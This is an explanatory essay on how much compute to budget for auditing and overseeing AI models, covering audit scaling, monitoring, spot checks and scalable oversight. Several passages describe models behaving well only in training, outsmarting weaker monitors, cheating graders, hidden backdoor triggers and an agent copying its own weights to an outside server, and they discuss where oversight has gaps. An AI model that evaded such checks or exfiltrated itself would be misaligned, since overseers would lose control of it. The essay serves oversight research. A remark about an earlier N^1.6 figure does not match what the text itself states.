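The amount of compute that is enough to audit today's models may be too little for larger ones, depending on how an audit's compute grows with model size. Training compute grows with N², where N is the number of parameters, if developers increase the training data in proportion to N, which gives roughly the lowest error for a given amount of compute. A model with ten times the parameters then takes 100 times as much compute to train.

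Suppose that three different audits each take 10% of the training compute of a current model:

| The audit's compute grows with | Current model | 10 times the parameters | 100 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| N² | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| N³ | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

The compute needed to run a fixed set of test prompts grows with N, the number of weights in the model. If an auditor switches off each weight in turn and runs the model once each time, the audit takes N runs. The compute for each run also grows with N, so the total grows with N². Doing the same for every pair of weights takes compute that grows with N³.

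How fast an audit's compute grows doesn't determine whether the audit is feasible. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama and runs of 1,000 tokens, a million test runs take 0.002% of the training compute. One run for each weight takes 1.6 times the training compute, and one for each pair of weights takes about 50 billion times the training compute. As models grow, the compute for one run per weight grows only in proportion to training compute, but it is larger from the start.

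Developers don't all follow the compute-optimal recipe. Meta trained Llama 3.3 on more than 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the usual compute-optimal figure, which raises the training compute without adding any weights to inspect. A mixture-of-experts model can instead raise audit compute relative to training compute, because an auditor may have to inspect all of its weights, not only the active ones. The scaling exponent is also different in the older work of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that the best number of parameters grows with training compute to the power 0.73. Training compute then grows only with about N^1.4, a more direct figure than the rough N^1.6 given earlier. If an audit grows with N², the ratio of audit compute to training compute would rise by a factor of about 4 for every tenfold increase in parameters.

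### Tying the budget to training

The simplest rule is to reserve a fixed share of training compute for auditing. A share of 10% would cover 4.5 billion runs of the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 1,000 tokens each. If none of them failed, the failure rate would be below one in 1.5 billion. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would get ten times as many runs from the same share, so if none failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be ten times lower.

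For agents, the same share is enough for far fewer tests. If each task takes 100,000 tokens, 10% of Llama's training compute is enough for 45 million tasks, and the limit rises to one failure in 15 million. A fixed share also rewards using compute rather than finding faults, since a developer could use up its 10% on easy questions that every model passes.

A stricter rule would require auditing to use as much compute as training. Auditing takes this much compute in the Alignment Research Center's illustration of building an explanation during training. A developer with a fixed amount of compute could then use only half of it for training. Because training compute grows with N², the developer's model would have about 29% fewer parameters than a rival's model trained with the same total compute but no audit. With a 10% audit, it would have about 5% fewer.

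Whether it is worth using as much compute on an audit as on the model depends on the audit method. With random test runs, the developer can do ten times as many as with a 10% share, but may still miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody thinks to type. A method that could find such a backdoor from the weights might justify that much compute, but nobody has one that works on large models. Until then, a matching rule would mostly lead to more of the tests that developers already run, or to research.

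### Tying the budget to deployed use

A budget based on training doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. If people use the model ten times as much as the developer expected, there will be ten times as many failures at the same failure rate.

A budget based on deployed use grows with the number of failures. Monitoring grows this way automatically, because its classifier runs every time the model does. In the Llama example, a year of deployed use takes about 80% as much compute as training, so a classifier that adds 1% to each run would take about 0.8% as much as training. If ten times as many people used the model, it would take about 8%.

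Under the same rule, testing in advance takes far more compute, about three times as much as deployed use to rule out even one expected failure. A developer is much more likely to accept the 1% for monitoring. But a monitor catches only the failures it can detect before the answer reaches the user.

### Tying the budget to reinforcement learning

Stephen McAleer, an AI safety researcher, argues that work on alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) has to grow with the compute used for reinforcement learning. Noam Brown (2025) presented this argument on McAleer's behalf in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* and said where he disagreed with it.

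McAleer expects reinforcement learning with a lot of compute to produce models that are more capable, more focused on goals and harder to align. A developer could add a little alignment training at the end, but it would cover only some situations. The model might learn to distinguish those situations from real use and behave well only in training. Smaller, more trustworthy models could monitor the large one, but McAleer thinks it will eventually outsmart them.

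His alternative is to do alignment work throughout reinforcement learning, with methods that improve as they get more compute. In one method, a grader learns to recognise cheating while a second model searches for cheating that the grader misses. The developer then uses the grader to score the main model during training and to monitor it afterwards. As Brown points out, this requires cases where somebody knows whether the model cheated, and the grader may be less reliable where nobody does.

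Brown agrees that more capable models make the problem harder, but doubts that it is a new kind of problem. He thinks reinforcement learning amplifies a familiar problem, in which models find ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted. He also thinks weaker models may be able to monitor stronger ones, because monitoring is easier.

McAleer proposes no ratio, but we can estimate one from the earlier FLOP counts. If reinforcement learning takes 10N FLOP per generated token, a grader of the same size that reads every token once adds 2N, or 20%. A grader a tenth of the size adds 2%. Training the grader adds more, possibly a lot if it is trained against an opponent. The overhead stays at 20% if McAleer is right that small monitors will fail, because the grader then has to grow with the model, but it can fall as models grow if Brown is right.

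Anthropic's classifiers are evidence for Brown's view, but only for a model that isn't trying to deceive the classifiers. Researchers found GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement poor even though it is a strong model, so a large grader isn't necessarily good.

### Spot checks

An overseer can make very thorough checks without adding much total compute by making them rarely. In Christiano's version, the overseer picks a few actions at random and investigates them at length, with help from other AI systems. If a check takes as much compute as 1,000 runs and the overseer checks one run in 10,000, checking adds 1,000/10,000, or 10%, to the compute of deployed use. Checking one run in 100,000 adds 1%.

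Critics of this idea object that the model would have to work out a justification for every action in case it was checked, which could take more compute than the action itself. Christiano answers that the model can act first and prepare a justification only if the overseer asks for one. This saves compute as long as good actions are usually easy to defend afterwards.

When an overseer checks one run in 10,000, about 10,000 faults occur for each one it catches, however rare the fault is. Suppose people run the model 100 million times a day. A fault that affects one run in 1,000 occurs 100,000 times a day, and the overseer catches about ten of them, so the developer can start correcting it on the first day. A fault that affects one run in ten million occurs ten times a day, and the overseer catches one about every 1,000 days.

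Spot checks are therefore good for frequent faults that people can fix later, such as careless code or small billing errors. They can also deter a company from cutting corners, because the company can look up the size of the fine in advance. A model trained by trial and error, however, learns from a penalty only after receiving one.

A 10% overhead for auditing gives little protection when even one missed fault is unacceptable. If an agent makes one attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server, the overseer has a one in 10,000 chance of checking that run, and a penalty afterwards won't undo the copying. The developer has to check every run that could do such damage, and finish each check before the action takes effect. Screening every run with a probe and investigating only the ones it flags, as Anthropic does, can reduce the compute, but this works only if the probe flags the damaging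 run.

### How much time each action gets

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that the main difficulty in overseeing an AI will more commonly be the number of its actions. People could understand any one action if they spent long enough on it, but they can't spend that long on each. Discussions of oversight often concern a different problem, where the AI's actions are too subtle for anyone to understand.

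Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 code changes every week, and its reviewers have a total of 1,000 hours to check them, or six minutes per change. A backdoor that would take a reviewer two days to find is then about as likely to go unnoticed as one that nobody could ever find.

Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle to assess even with a project's entire budget. He finds this implausible for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society, which he doesn't expect to be much smarter than people. For those systems, a tool that cuts a two-day review to an hour would be valuable even if a patient reviewer could have found everything it revealed alone.

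The time available for each judgement also depends on how many judgements training requires. If a larger model learns as much from 1,000 judgements as a smaller one does from 100,000, the developer can spend 100 times as long on each without increasing the total time. People who assume that future models will require as many judgements as current ones may therefore be too pessimistic about oversight. Shlegeris would like to see careful research on how the best balance between the number and quality of judgements changes with model size.

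He also distinguishes between overseers who can't make enough judgements and overseers who make them too late. Hiring more reviewers or running more copies of an AI reviewer increases the number of judgements but does less to reduce delay, because a two-day review still takes two days unless the reviewers can divide it between them. Meanwhile, the agent either waits or goes ahead without approval.
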